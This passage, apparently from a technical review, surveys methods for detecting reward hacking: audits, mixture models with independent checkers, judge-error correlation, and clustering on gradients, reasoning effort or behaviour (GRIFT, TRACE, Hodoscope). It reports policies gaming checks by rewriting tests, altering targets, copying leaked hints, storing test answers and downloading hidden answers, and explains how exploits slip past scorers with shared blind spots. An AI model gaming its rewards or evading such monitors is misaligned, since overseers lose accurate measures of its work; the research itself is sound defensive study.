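| Correction without projection | 25% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Correction without projection | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |

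All the trained policies passed about 99% of the time, whether 2% or 98% of their responses were correct. When a quarter of accepted responses were audited, the projected correction used 72 audits per run on average, compared with about 293 for full auditing. Projection raised correctness sooner but did not improve the final result. After five rounds of full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85% with projection and 66% without.

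The theoretical guarantee for the projected correction assumes that audits cover every hack the policy produces, so it doesn't apply to the results with a quarter audited. Those results may also be unusually good, because nearly all the hacks probably came from one behaviour, copying the hint. A policy with dozens of unrelated exploits might need many more audits.

The correction changed the policy but did not identify the hacks among the unaudited samples. To remove hacks from a saved batch, an analyst would still need a way to find them.

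### How knowledge of the task breaks the tie

The proofs allow every labelling consistent with the verifier, even absurd ones. In the digit task, the swapped labelling would count a copied hint with wrong digits as correct and a perfect answer as wrong. Anyone who understood the replacement rules could reject that labelling. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge can remove the ambiguity, and that their results don't mean every monitor fails on every task.

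An audit supplies this kind of knowledge for only one response. If 800 different responses pass, auditing one still leaves 2⁷⁹⁹ possible ways to label the others. The audit helps judge those responses only if similar responses tend to have the same label. The correction in the digit experiment relied on something similar, because the parameter changes that discouraged audited copies also discouraged unaudited ones.

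Measured error rates for the verifier are another kind of outside knowledge, and they can reveal how many responses are correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe a verifier that wrongly accepts a fraction a of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects a fraction b of correct ones. The pass rate is then a + (1 − a − b) times the correct share, so

correct share = (pass rate − a)/(1 − a − b).

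In the pass/fail example, 40% of responses are incorrect and the verifier accepts half of them, so a = 0.5 and b = 0. The formula gives (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 60%, which is the true share of correct responses.

Estimating the share of correct responses from the verifier's earlier error rates can fail badly if the policy learns to trigger the verifier's errors. In the digit experiment, the verifier accepted about 56% of incorrect responses before reinforcement learning. Combining that rate with the final pass rate of 99.4% gives an estimated correct share of 98.6%, but the true share was 2.2%. By then the verifier was accepting more than 99% of incorrect responses, because nearly all of them had the right last two digits. An analyst would need to re-measure the error rates by auditing current samples.

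### When verifiers reject correct answers

Moya and colleagues assume the verifier never rejects a correct answer (b = 0), but real verifiers often do. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and the checker had most often rejected these because it could not handle their language, format or notation.

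The limits on detection and identification still hold if the verifier can reject correct answers. There are then more possible labellings, but they still include the pairs used in the proofs.

The membership probability of 0.25 in the pass/fail example also stays the same, because a correct answer that the verifier rejects is still an honest sample. But if the verifier rejected 10% of correct answers, the 60% of samples that were correct and passed would imply another 6.7% that were correct but failed, so a third of the failures would be correct answers.

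The guarantee for the projected correction is weaker when the verifier rejects some correct responses. The correction can then make hacks rarer and accepted correct responses more common but still lower total correctness, if rejected correct responses decline faster than accepted ones increase.

### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment that records the pass/fail reward and true correctness separately. The policy receives several numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using each number exactly once. It returns one file with the problem and its solution and another with the test, so it can pass by solving the problem, but also by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the test to accept anything.

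The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. Training uses the proxy reward and a reward for correct formatting, while the true reward serves only to measure exploitation.

Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to exploit the reward. The researchers then trained models to imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% (roughly 190) were exploits. Every solution had the same proxy reward, so filtering on that reward could not have removed the exploits.

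The table shows how often one model from each kind of training exploits the reward, both when it always chooses its most likely next word and when it uses ordinary random sampling.

| Model | Training | Most likely words | Random sampling | Main exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 96.3% | 85.0% | Rewriting the test |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning only | 60.7% | 60.0% | Changing the target |

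When Khalifa and colleagues removed the few exploits from the imitated solutions and repeated the training of the 7B model, exploitation stayed near zero and the average true reward reached about 0.78. The effect of these exploits depended on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B hardly exploited the reward even after imitating the unfiltered solutions.

The exploits are easy to find even though they earn the same reward as honest solutions. A wrong solution can pass only if the policy has changed the numbers, the target or the test, so comparing the returned files with the originals catches every exploit without checking the arithmetic. This works because the researchers know that an honest solution leaves those parts of the files alone. In ordinary software work, honest programmers often edit tests, so the same check would produce many false alarms.

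Comparing files also misses exploits inside the solution. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and found solutions that stored the answers to the visible tests. They used another language model to identify these exploits. Among the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solutions that passed the visible tests, 41% were exploits, up from 4% before this training.

Some wrong solutions show no sign of cheating. One program for a LeetCode problem handled overlapping time intervals incorrectly but passed because none of the visible tests included an overlap. Khalifa and colleagues treat this as an ordinary bug, but under the definition used here the program is still an exploiting sample. Finding it would take a test with overlapping intervals or someone who could spot the bug.

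## Can several independent scores do what one reward cannot?

One way to find exploits that pass the tests is to score every sample again by other means, such as hidden tests, a language-model reviewer or a scan for edits to the test files. Many different splits into two groups can fit a single score, but three scores can narrow these to one if they are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether a sample is exploiting, its result on one score doesn't help us predict its results on the others.

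The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors may need to know how accurate a diagnostic test is without knowing which patients are ill. *Nonparametric Estimation of Component Distributions in a Multivariate Mixture* (Hall and Zhou, 2003) proved that three conditionally independent tests are enough to determine how common the disease is and how each test's results are distributed among healthy and ill patients, without assuming that those distributions are normal or have any other particular shape.

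### Why two checkers are not enough

Suppose 20% of samples exploit the reward, and three checkers each give a yes/no verdict. Checker A flags 80% of exploiting samples, B flags 70% and C flags 60%. Each also flags 20% of honest samples. A checker's accuracy gap is the difference between its two rates, so it is 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C.

An analyst who uses only A and B sees that A flags 32% of all samples, B flags 30%, and both flag 14.4%. If the verdicts were independent, both would flag only 9.6%. The difference, 0.048 as a proportion, is the covariance between the two checkers, and it arises because exploits tend to set off both. The table shows three explanations that fit all three rates.

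| | True values | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting share | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| A flags exploiting / honest samples | 80% / 20% | 92% / 17% | 56% / 8% |
| B flags exploiting / honest samples | 70% / 20% | 62% / 22% | 50% / 10% |
| Both flag | 14.4% | 14.4% | 14.4% |

The covariance equals w(1 − w) times the product of the two accuracy gaps. It can therefore stay the same if A is more accurate and B less accurate, as in the first alternative, or if the exploiting share is different and both gaps are rescaled, as in the second.

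Hall and Zhou showed that continuous scores leave the same two kinds of freedom. Let f₁₂ be the joint density of two scores, f₁ and f₂ their separate densities, and g and h the densities for honest and exploiting samples as before. Then

f₁₂ − f₁f₂ = w(1 − w)(h₁ − g₁)(h₂ − g₂).

The data determine the product on the right, but stretching one difference and shrinking the other leaves it unchanged.

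Two scores can be enough in special cases. *Identifying Finite Mixtures of Nonparametric Product Distributions and Causal Inference of Confounders* (Sgouritsa, Janzing and colleagues, 2013) describes one, in which neither group's distribution on either score can be written as a mixture that includes the other group's. This is mutual irreducibility again, and it is just as hard to check here.

### What the third checker adds

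Checker C has a covariance of 0.0384 with A and 0.032 with B. This rules out the first alternative, because C would need two different accuracy gaps, 0.32 to match its covariance with A and 0.5 to match its covariance with B.

The second alternative still fits, since a gap of 0.32 for C would match both covariances. To rule it out, the analyst needs the third moment. For each sample, they subtract each checker's average from its verdict (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise) and multiply the three results, then average this product over all samples. The true mixture gives 0.01152, while an exploiting share of 50% gives zero. All three checkers flag 7.4% of samples under the true mixture but would flag 6.2% under the alternative.

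The analyst can recover the share and the gaps in four steps:

1. Multiply A's two covariances and divide by the covariance between B and C: 0.048 × 0.0384/0.032 = 0.0576. The gaps of B and C cancel, leaving w(1 − w) times the square of A's gap. The square root is 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.20 for B and 0.16 for C.
2. Multiply these three numbers to get 0.00768, and divide the third moment by the result: 0.01152/0.00768 = 1.5. This ratio equals (1 − 2w)/√(w(1 − w)).
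3. Solve for the share. Squaring the ratio gives w(1 − w) = 1/(1.5² + 4) = 0.16, so w is 0.2 or 0.8. The ratio is positive, which selects 0.2.
4. Divide the numbers from step 1 by √0.16 = 0.4. The gaps are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

A flags 32% of all samples, so it flags 0.32 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 20% of honest samples and 0.2 + 0.6 = 80% of exploiting ones.

Step 1 took positive square roots. With negative roots, the ratio in step 2 is −1.5, the share is 0.8 and the gaps are −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4. As in the EM example, the swapped groups fit equally well, so the analyst has to assume that the checkers flag exploiting samples more often than honest ones.

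The calculation is exact only with unlimited data. With 1,000 samples, the third moment has a standard error of about 0.0035. Moving it one standard error up or down, with the covariances held fixed, changes the estimated share to 15% or 27%.

Even with the right share and gaps, the verdicts leave some samples in doubt.

| Checkers that flag the sample | Share of all samples | Membership probability |
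|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 7.4% | 0.91 |
| A and B | 7.0% | 0.64 |
| A and C | 5.4% | 0.53 |
| B and C | 4.2% | 0.40 |
| A only | 12.2% | 0.16 |
| B only | 11.4% | 0.10 |
| C only | 11.0% | 0.07 |
| None | 41.4% | 0.01 |

The rule with the fewest errors flags the first three rows. It finds 70% of the exploits, and 71% of the samples it flags are exploits. In principle, three mediocre checkers are enough to estimate the exact share of samples that are exploits, but finding more of the exploits at the same precision would require better checkers or more of them.

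### Other scales and more than two groups

The same reasoning works for continuous scores. If the analyst picks a cut-off for each score and flags samples above it, the four steps give the fraction of each group above each cut-off. Repeating this with other cut-offs gives the full distribution of each score in each group. Hall and Zhou require only that no two scores are independent across the whole batch, which for two groups means that each score must be distributed differently in honest and exploiting samples.

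Estimating these distributions can still be hard. Hall and Zhou simulated three normal scores with separations of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5. Using a method that assumes no particular shape for the distributions, they had trouble estimating the share of samples from each one, even with 1,000 samples.

Policy samples often fall into three groups: honest failures, honest successes and exploits. In *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) proved that three scores are still enough if, on each score, no group's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. Yes/no checkers can't meet this condition, because each group has a single flag rate on each checker, and with three groups one distribution is always a weighted combination of the other two. Allman and colleagues show that five yes/no checkers are enough for almost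 all flag rates. They also describe a known case in which four are not enough, even though four checkers give 15 independent frequencies for 14 unknowns.

Treating the honest samples as one group would not avoid the problem, because honest successes would tend to do well on every score and honest failures badly, so the scores would not be independent within that group. An analyst could instead keep only the samples that passed a pass/fail reward. This removes the honest failures, and every remaining wrong answer is an exploit under the definition used here. The reward then can't be one of the three scores, because it is the same for every remaining sample.

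It may be easier to run one judge several times than to find three different scorers. Vandermeulen and Scott (2016) study data with several independent draws from the same unknown group in *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models*. As with repeated pass/fail tests, recovering two groups takes three draws per sample if the analyst knows that there are at most two. With four draws, no other mixture could produce the same data, however many groups it has. But all honest samples must share one distribution of ratings and all exploiting samples another, an assumption that real judges violate badly.

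### Weaver and FUSE

Two recent systems apply these ideas to language-model outputs. Both generate many answers to a question, score them with several imperfect verifiers, and try to select a correct one.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, which combines up to 33 reward models and language-model judges. Weaver converts each score to a yes/no verdict, discards the weakest verifiers, and assumes that the rest are independent given whether the answer is correct. It estimates the overall share of correct answers from labels on 1% of the data, so it does not need a third moment. In the example, dividing the 0.0576 from step 1 by 0.2 × 0.8 gives 0.36, the square of A's gap.

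The open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems. On average, its first answer was right 68.4% of the time and its most common answer 72.2%. The answer Weaver selected was right 87.7% of the time, close to the limit of 91.9% set by the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 100.

*FUSE* (Fully Unsupervised Score Ensembling; Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels. It assumes that more than half of the verifiers are better than chance, which rules out the swapped solution. It also provides a way to check for dependence. If the verifiers are conditionally independent, dividing the third moment of three verifiers by the covariance of two of them gives (1 − 2w) times the remaining verifier's accuracy gap. For checker C this is 0.01152/0.048 = 0.24. With a fourth checker, the analyst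 could calculate the same quantity for C from other pairs. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the independence assumption is false.

FUSE converts each verifier's scores to yes-or-no verdicts, using the cut-offs that make the verdicts agree best. It then estimates the verifiers' accuracy much as in the four steps. From these estimates it computes the probability that each answer is correct, and it uses these probabilities in place of labels to learn how to weight the original scores.

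The table shows how often different ways of choosing an answer were right.

| Questions | Model writing the answers | Random choice | Highest average score | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 38.4% | 42.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3% | 57.6% | 64.4% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Llama 3.3 70B | 78.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
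| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 51.4% | 54.3% |
| Olympiad problems (IMO Shortlist) | Qwen3-30B | 53.3% | 63.8% | 63.8% |

Much of the benefit comes from using several verifiers, and simply averaging their scores gives most of it on the mathematics problems. The weights matter more when the verifiers differ in quality. In this comparison, Weaver scored 64.1% on the science questions with the 70B model, about the same as FUSE but below the 72.1% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report.

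Both systems look for correct answers in general rather than for exploits, and neither study trained a policy against the verifiers. Selecting one good answer out of 100 is also easier than labelling all 100. The results show that agreement between scorers can help identify ordinary mistakes, but they provide little evidence about mistakes that a policy has learned because they earn reward.

### When the scorers share a blind spot

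The main objection to this approach is that exploits occur where scorers err, and different scorers often err in the same places. Suppose 20% of samples are exploits, but half of them use a trick that none of the three checkers recognises, so the checkers flag these samples at the same rates as honest ones. The verdicts then have the same distribution as in a batch with 10% exploits. The four steps therefore estimate the share of exploits at 10%, with the usual gaps of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and FUSE's check for dependence detects no problem. The method has separated the samples that look suspicious from those that don't, leaving half of the exploits in the second group.

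Training probably makes this worse, because it rewards whatever the scorer overrates. Scorers kept out of training help only to the extent that their errors differ from those of the training reward.

Reward models often share errors. Lee and colleagues cite an early study, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which replaced single reward models with groups. The groups reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because some flaws were common to every model in the group. In later work on selecting answers, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute to correlated biases on hard examples. Lee and colleagues also tested an older method that assumes full independence, and it did worse than a simple average in 7 of 10 settings.

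Variation within a group also makes scores dependent. Hall and Zhou give the example of patients whose illness varies in ways that the labels "healthy" and "ill" do not capture. A severe case may trigger every test while a mild one triggers none, so results are correlated among ill patients even if the tests err independently on any given patient. Exploits also vary, from crude ones that overwrite the checker to subtle ones that fail only on rare inputs. Hall and Zhou show that when samples vary like this, even a very large number of scores may not determine the distributions within each group.

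### Ten ratings worth one or two

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured how much a judge's repeated ratings of the same item depend on one another. They asked seven open-weight models whether a response agreed with a reference answer, using three versions of the prompt, one of which omitted the reference answer. Each model rated each of 250 items ten times per prompt, and the researchers compared the resulting 52,500 judgments with human labels.

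If two ratings of the same item have a correlation of ρ within each group, then N ratings carry as much information as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the correlation was 0.71 with the standard prompt, so ten ratings were worth 1.35 independent ones. No number of further ratings could raise this above 1/0.71, or about 1.4. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 across all models and prompts.

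A model that assumes independent scores gives confident wrong answers when a judge repeats its mistakes. If the judge makes the same mistake ten times, the model treats the unanimous verdict as strong evidence that it is right. Zhang and Martinez fitted this model separately in 42 settings, covering every combination of judge, prompt and half of the benchmark. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted responses missed the true value in all 42, and it always underestimated the total error rate.

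These were repeated ratings from one judge, and ratings from different judges may well be less correlated. The study shows that sampling the same judge again is a poor substitute for using a different scorer.

### Modelling the dependence

Zhang and Martinez's solution is a beta-binomial model. It gives each item its own probability of acceptance, drawn from one distribution for correct responses and another for incorrect ones, and adds a single parameter for the correlation between ratings. This raises the number of ratings needed from three to five for almost all parameter values. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the model's 95% intervals for the share of correct responses and the rate of wrong acceptances contained the true value about 90% of the time. The estimates were much less precise, however, with intervals for the rate of wrong acceptances about twelve times as wide.

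The correction works less well when the correlation is very high. In simulations with ten ratings, a correlation of 0.9 and a true total error rate of 25%, the new model's estimates were still 19 percentage points too low on average.

How well the model recovered individual labels depended mostly on the judge's accuracy gap, defined here as the rate at which the judge accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. Ranking accuracy in the table is the chance that the model ranks a random correct response above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

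| Accuracy gap | Ranking accuracy | Average error in the estimated share of correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.48 | 34 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.70 | 12 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.85 | 5 points |
| Above 0.8 | 0.96 | 3 points |

In seven settings, all without a reference answer, the gap was zero or negative and the ranking was worse than chance. A policy that learns to fool a judge could cause the same problem by getting the judge to accept exploits more often than honest answers. The mixture model would then confidently swap the labels of the two groups.

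Labels improved the estimated share but not the ranking. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the true labels of 10% of items, the average error in the estimated share fell from 12 to 3 points in the settings with a positive gap. Ranking accuracy on the other items fell from 0.81 to 0.75. If a judge rates correct and incorrect responses nearly alike, labels help only with estimating the share, as audits do with pass/fail rewards.

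An analyst can also combine dependent scorers into blocks. Allman and colleagues' theorem still applies when each "score" is a set of numbers. The numbers within a set can depend on one another in any way, as long as three sets are independent given the true group. One block could hold the scores from all the language-model judges, another the hidden test results, and a third a record of which files the program changed. These sources seem more likely than three judges to fail for different reasons, although a subtle exploit could still get past all of them.

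With enough labelled examples, an analyst can learn the dependence between classifiers' errors directly. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) note that classifiers can make independent errors on any one text and still have correlated errors across texts. They use labelled data to fit a model of the true label and all the classifiers' answers that also takes into account the content of each text. They then use it to choose which classifier to consult next and when to stop. For reward hacking, however, the labelled data may not include exploits that a policy discovers later.

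### What remains without independence

If the scorers' errors can depend on one another in any way, their verdicts alone don't narrow down the share of samples that are exploiting the reward. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, using the same argument that applies to equal rewards. The exploiting and non-exploiting samples could both have the observed distribution of verdicts, so the exploiting share could be anything from 0 to 100%.

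It does not help to assume that exploits receive at least as many flags as honest samples, because the assumption also holds when the two distributions are identical. Chen and colleagues also prove that a 95% confidence interval valid under such weak assumptions must cover the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time. Agreement between scorers is informative only if the analyst assumes something about how the scorers err.

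Audits can replace the independence assumption. Suppose they establish that a checker flags at least a fraction a of exploiting samples and clears at least a fraction b of honest ones. If the checker flags a fraction q of all samples, then

(q + b − 1)/b ≤ w ≤ q/a.

For checker A, q is 0.32. If the audits show that a and b are both at least 0.8, the exploiting share is between 15% and 40%. The true value is 20%.

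Auditing the samples on which the checkers agree gives another bound. All three checkers flag 7.4% of samples. If at least 90% of these are exploits, then exploits make up at least 6.6% of the batch, no matter how dependent the checkers are on each other.

It helps to record which scorer gave each verdict instead of just counting flags. In an example with three language models labelling text as toxic or not, Chen and colleagues found that calibrating each model separately roughly halved the width of the bounds.

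As in the digit task, old audits can mislead once the policy has changed. If the exploiting share rose to 50% while new tricks cut checker A's detection rate from 80% to 30%, A would flag only 25% of samples, fewer than before. An analyst using the old audit figures would put the share between 6% and 31%, and might conclude that exploitation had declined.

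## Does clustering on behaviour or model internals find the exploits?

Two samples that earn the same reward can still differ in how the model produced them. Several recent methods still sort samples into two groups, but instead of the reward they use richer features, such as the model's internal computation or the actions it took. These methods found most of the exploits when researchers planted a single loophole. There is much less evidence about exploits that arise naturally.

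### Gradient fingerprints

GRIFT, the gradient fingerprint method of Wang and colleagues, describes each response by the change to the model that would make that response more likely. Copying a leaked answer and working out a solution should correspond to different changes, even if the written reasoning looks the same. GRIFT computes a fingerprint in three steps:

1. Choose the five layers of the network whose output differs most from that of the layer before.
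2. Add a small set of adjustable parameters to each chosen layer, and compute the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to them.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random matrix and rescale it to length 1, so that only its direction matters.

K-means then splits the fingerprints into two clusters. It alternates between assigning each fingerprint to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its fingerprints. This is much like EM, but with every membership set to 0 or 1. Afterwards, GRIFT gives each sample a score between 0 and 1. If D_h and D_g are the squared distances from its fingerprint to the exploiting and honest centres, the score is

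e^(−D_h) / (e^(−D_h) + e^(−D_g)).

This score is the membership probability for a mixture of two normal distributions with equal shares and a variance of 1/2 in every direction. The shares and variance are not estimated from the data, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of exploitation. Because every fingerprint has length 1, the squared distances differ by at most 4, which keeps the score between 0.02 and 0.98 even in the clearest cases.

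Wang and colleagues measured performance with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged samples that belong to the target group and recall R is the share of the target group that was flagged. They compared GRIFT with TRACE, described below, and with a language model that read the written reasoning.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Language model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
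| Logic puzzles | About 80% | About 60% | About 40% |
| Code | About 80% | About 60% | About 10% |
| Mathematics, early in training | About 77% | At most 53% | At most 43% |

GRIFT had an advantage because it used 32 inspected examples at each checkpoint, while the other methods used none. But the gradients also seem to matter. On the mathematics problems, clustering the model's internal activations from the same layers gave an F1 of 65%, and clustering a numerical summary of the text gave 58%.

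A full mixture model had almost no advantage over K-means. In one comparison on the mathematics problems, a normal mixture with four components reached 75.8% and K-means with two clusters reached 75.0%. HDBSCAN, which groups points by density and sets the number of clusters automatically, reached 56.5%. The best method varied between checkpoints, so Wang and colleagues chose K-means for its simplicity.

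### What 32 inspected examples can hide

GRIFT labels each cluster by having a language model judge the 16 samples nearest its centre. In the code experiments, the language model judged 94% to 100% of the central samples in the honest cluster to be honest. But when Wang and colleagues applied a more reliable test to the whole cluster, only 55% to 59% of its samples passed. The central samples are probably the clearest cases, and the language model also tended to miss exploits.

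The clusters still got the right names, since only about 9% of the other cluster was honest. The 32 inspections were enough to name the clusters, but an analyst who used them to measure purity would have missed that more than 40% of the "honest" cluster was exploits.

### When exploits fill the batch

On the mathematics problems, GRIFT's F1 fell from 77% at step 5 to 67% at step 15 and 16% at step 20, when 92% of the samples were exploits. Wang and colleagues explain that K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it splits the large group instead of isolating the small one.

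If exploits were the target group, flagging every sample at step 20 would have given an F1 of 96%. GRIFT's 16% therefore probably measures how well it found the few remaining honest samples. Splitting the samples in half at random would have scored 14% on that measure.

Wang and colleagues consider detection less useful this late in training. But the preference for clusters of equal size should also cause trouble when exploits are rare, which is when an early warning would be most useful. They tested the period when exploitation was present but not yet dominant, so their results provide little evidence of how well clustering would work on a batch with 5% exploits.

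Two clusters can also be too few. On the logic puzzles, the fingerprints formed roughly two clusters at step 10 and three at step 25, and F1 fell from 83% to 77%.

Even an imperfect split can help filter training data. Of the mathematics responses GRIFT kept, 88% passed the test for honest work, compared with 71% of those TRACE kept. Further training on the responses GRIFT kept raised true accuracy from 30.5% to 37.1%, while training on a random selection of correct answers raised it to 32.0%.

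### Measuring reasoning effort

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRACE, which gives each response a single score. It relies on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the task. TRACE cuts the model's written reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer at each point, and records the average reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of reasoning used.

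TRACE gives a model a score of about 0.2 if it can earn the reward only after 80% of its reasoning. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn the reward after 10% and score about 0.9. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the average for the policy before reinforcement learning. This method assumes that the earlier policy did not exploit the reward.

In one experiment, about a quarter of the mathematics problems contained a leaked answer. Once the model had learned to use these answers, TRACE reached an F1 above 80%. In a code experiment, TRACE reached only about 60%, but a language model reading the reasoning stayed below 10%.

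A model can get a high TRACE score without exploiting the reward, for example when it reaches the answer to an easy problem early and keeps writing. TRACE also works poorly when the model can guess the answer, as on multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold using problems known to have no loopholes.

They also clustered the TRACE scores with K-means and asked another language model to compare the two clusters. The model identified the planted loophole, a correct answer disguised as a problem number. But they had already stated in the prompt that exploiting cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so this is weak evidence that the method could reveal an unknown loophole.

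A TRACE score is a single number, like a reward, so the same problems of overlap and naming apply. But it may separate the groups better than reward does, and Heinrich and Kahn recommend looking for a measurement that separates them well.

### Distance from earlier responses

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looks for responses unlike those the model wrote before reinforcement learning. It uses a reward model called InfoRM, which is trained to compress each response into a list of numbers, keeping only the information that predicts human preferences.

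Let μ be the average list for the earlier responses and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. For a new response with list s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This measures distance relative to the usual variation. Suppose two uncorrelated numbers describe each response, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. A response one unit from average on only the first number has a distance of 1, and a response one unit from average on only the second has a distance of 5. If the earlier responses are normally distributed, about 61% of them would be at least as far from average as the first response, but only about 4 in a million would be at least as far as the second. Miao and colleagues flag a response when the probability of a distance at least that large is below 1%.

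In tests of InfoRM with four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploits were consistently far from the earlier responses, while other new responses stayed close. The share of flagged responses was low early in training and rose sharply later. In a standard reward model, however, unusual responses did not reliably indicate exploitation.

This method models only the earlier responses, so it doesn't need the two groups to be of similar size. But its cut-off produces false alarms by design. If 10,000 responses include 100 exploits and the method catches all of them, it will also flag about 99 honest responses, so about half of its alarms will be false. The rate could be higher in practice, because Miao and colleagues remove extreme earlier responses before measuring their spread, which makes ordinary responses look more unusual. Training may also teach the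 model new and better ways to answer, which could look unusual too.

### Comparing groups of runs

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compare the behaviour of different groups of agents, such as several models on the same benchmark. A language model summarises what each action did and why, leaving out names specific to the project. Hodoscope converts the summaries into points on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions are close together. At each point, it calculates

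density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions.

A reviewer then reads actions from the regions with the largest differences. Hodoscope spaces out its suggestions so that the reviewer does not keep reading the same kind of action.

Hodoscope's method resembles the earlier comparison of two reward batches, but it subtracts densities instead of dividing them. Suppose a routine action makes up 10% of one group's actions and 7% of another's, while an exploit makes up 2% of the first group's and none of the second's. If both occupy equal areas on the map, subtraction ranks the routine action higher because its share differs by 3 percentage points and the exploit's by only 2, whereas division would rank the exploit first. Hodoscope also spaces out its suggestions, which helps the reviewer reach the exploit despite its lower rank.

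The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, to reach the first confirmed exploit.

| Benchmark | Hodoscope | HDBSCAN | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 20 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 87 | 29 |

HDBSCAN did worse even though Zhong and colleagues used the true labels to choose its settings.

The Commit0 exploit was previously unknown. The benchmark asks agents to rewrite code that its designers removed, but agents could recover the original from the project's version history. After the maintainers fixed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12.5 points. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests there were 16 tasks. If so, those four models lost only two tasks each, and some of the drop could be chance.

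Finding the first exploit quickly helps with detection, but the reviewer still has to find the rest. Hodoscope also needs groups that behave differently, because an exploit that every model uses equally often produces no difference between groups.

### Detectors trained on labelled examples

When labelled exploits are available, a detector can learn from them directly. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network on Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of runs by agents working at a command line. The network had an AUC of 0.947, meaning it ranked a random exploiting run above a random honest one 94.7% of the time. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 83% of exploits.

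About a third of the test runs were exploits, and at that rate 89% of flagged runs would be exploits. In a batch with 5% exploits, the same detection rates would mean that only 47% of flagged runs were exploits.

The detector relied heavily on the agent's written reasoning, and its AUC fell to 0.621 without that text. A new network trained without the text reached an AUC of 0.763 and caught 23% of the exploits at the same false-alarm rate. Language-model judges reached 0.917 on similar runs without reasoning, although the honest runs in that comparison were easier to recognise. The agents' actions therefore probably contain more evidence than the small network could use.

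Belenky and colleagues first tried to discover types of exploit by clustering. They ran HDBSCAN on the network's output, had a language model name the clusters, and retrained the network with those names. The agreement between the clusters and the exploit labels was 0.054, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Good results on one dataset may not carry over to another. In RH-Detect, Quan and colleagues asked six language models to judge 5,021 samples from six sources, without extra training. The best AUC was 0.962. But four of the strongest models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two sources with long tool-using runs than on the other sources, and they found a much smaller share of the exploits there.

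Quan and colleagues also trained a smaller model on five sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one source it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Performance fell further when the response format changed. A detector trained on open-ended responses had an AUC of 0.997 on similar responses but 0.445, worse than chance, on multiple-choice ones.

Removing reasoning text raised one small judge model's AUC from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered a stronger one's from 0.977 to 0.950.

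### When the transcript is not enough

Sometimes the evidence of an exploit is missing from the transcript. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to match duplicate telecom records. One agent built a matching program from the data provided, while another downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both earned the same reward, and the submitted file does not record how the agent produced it.

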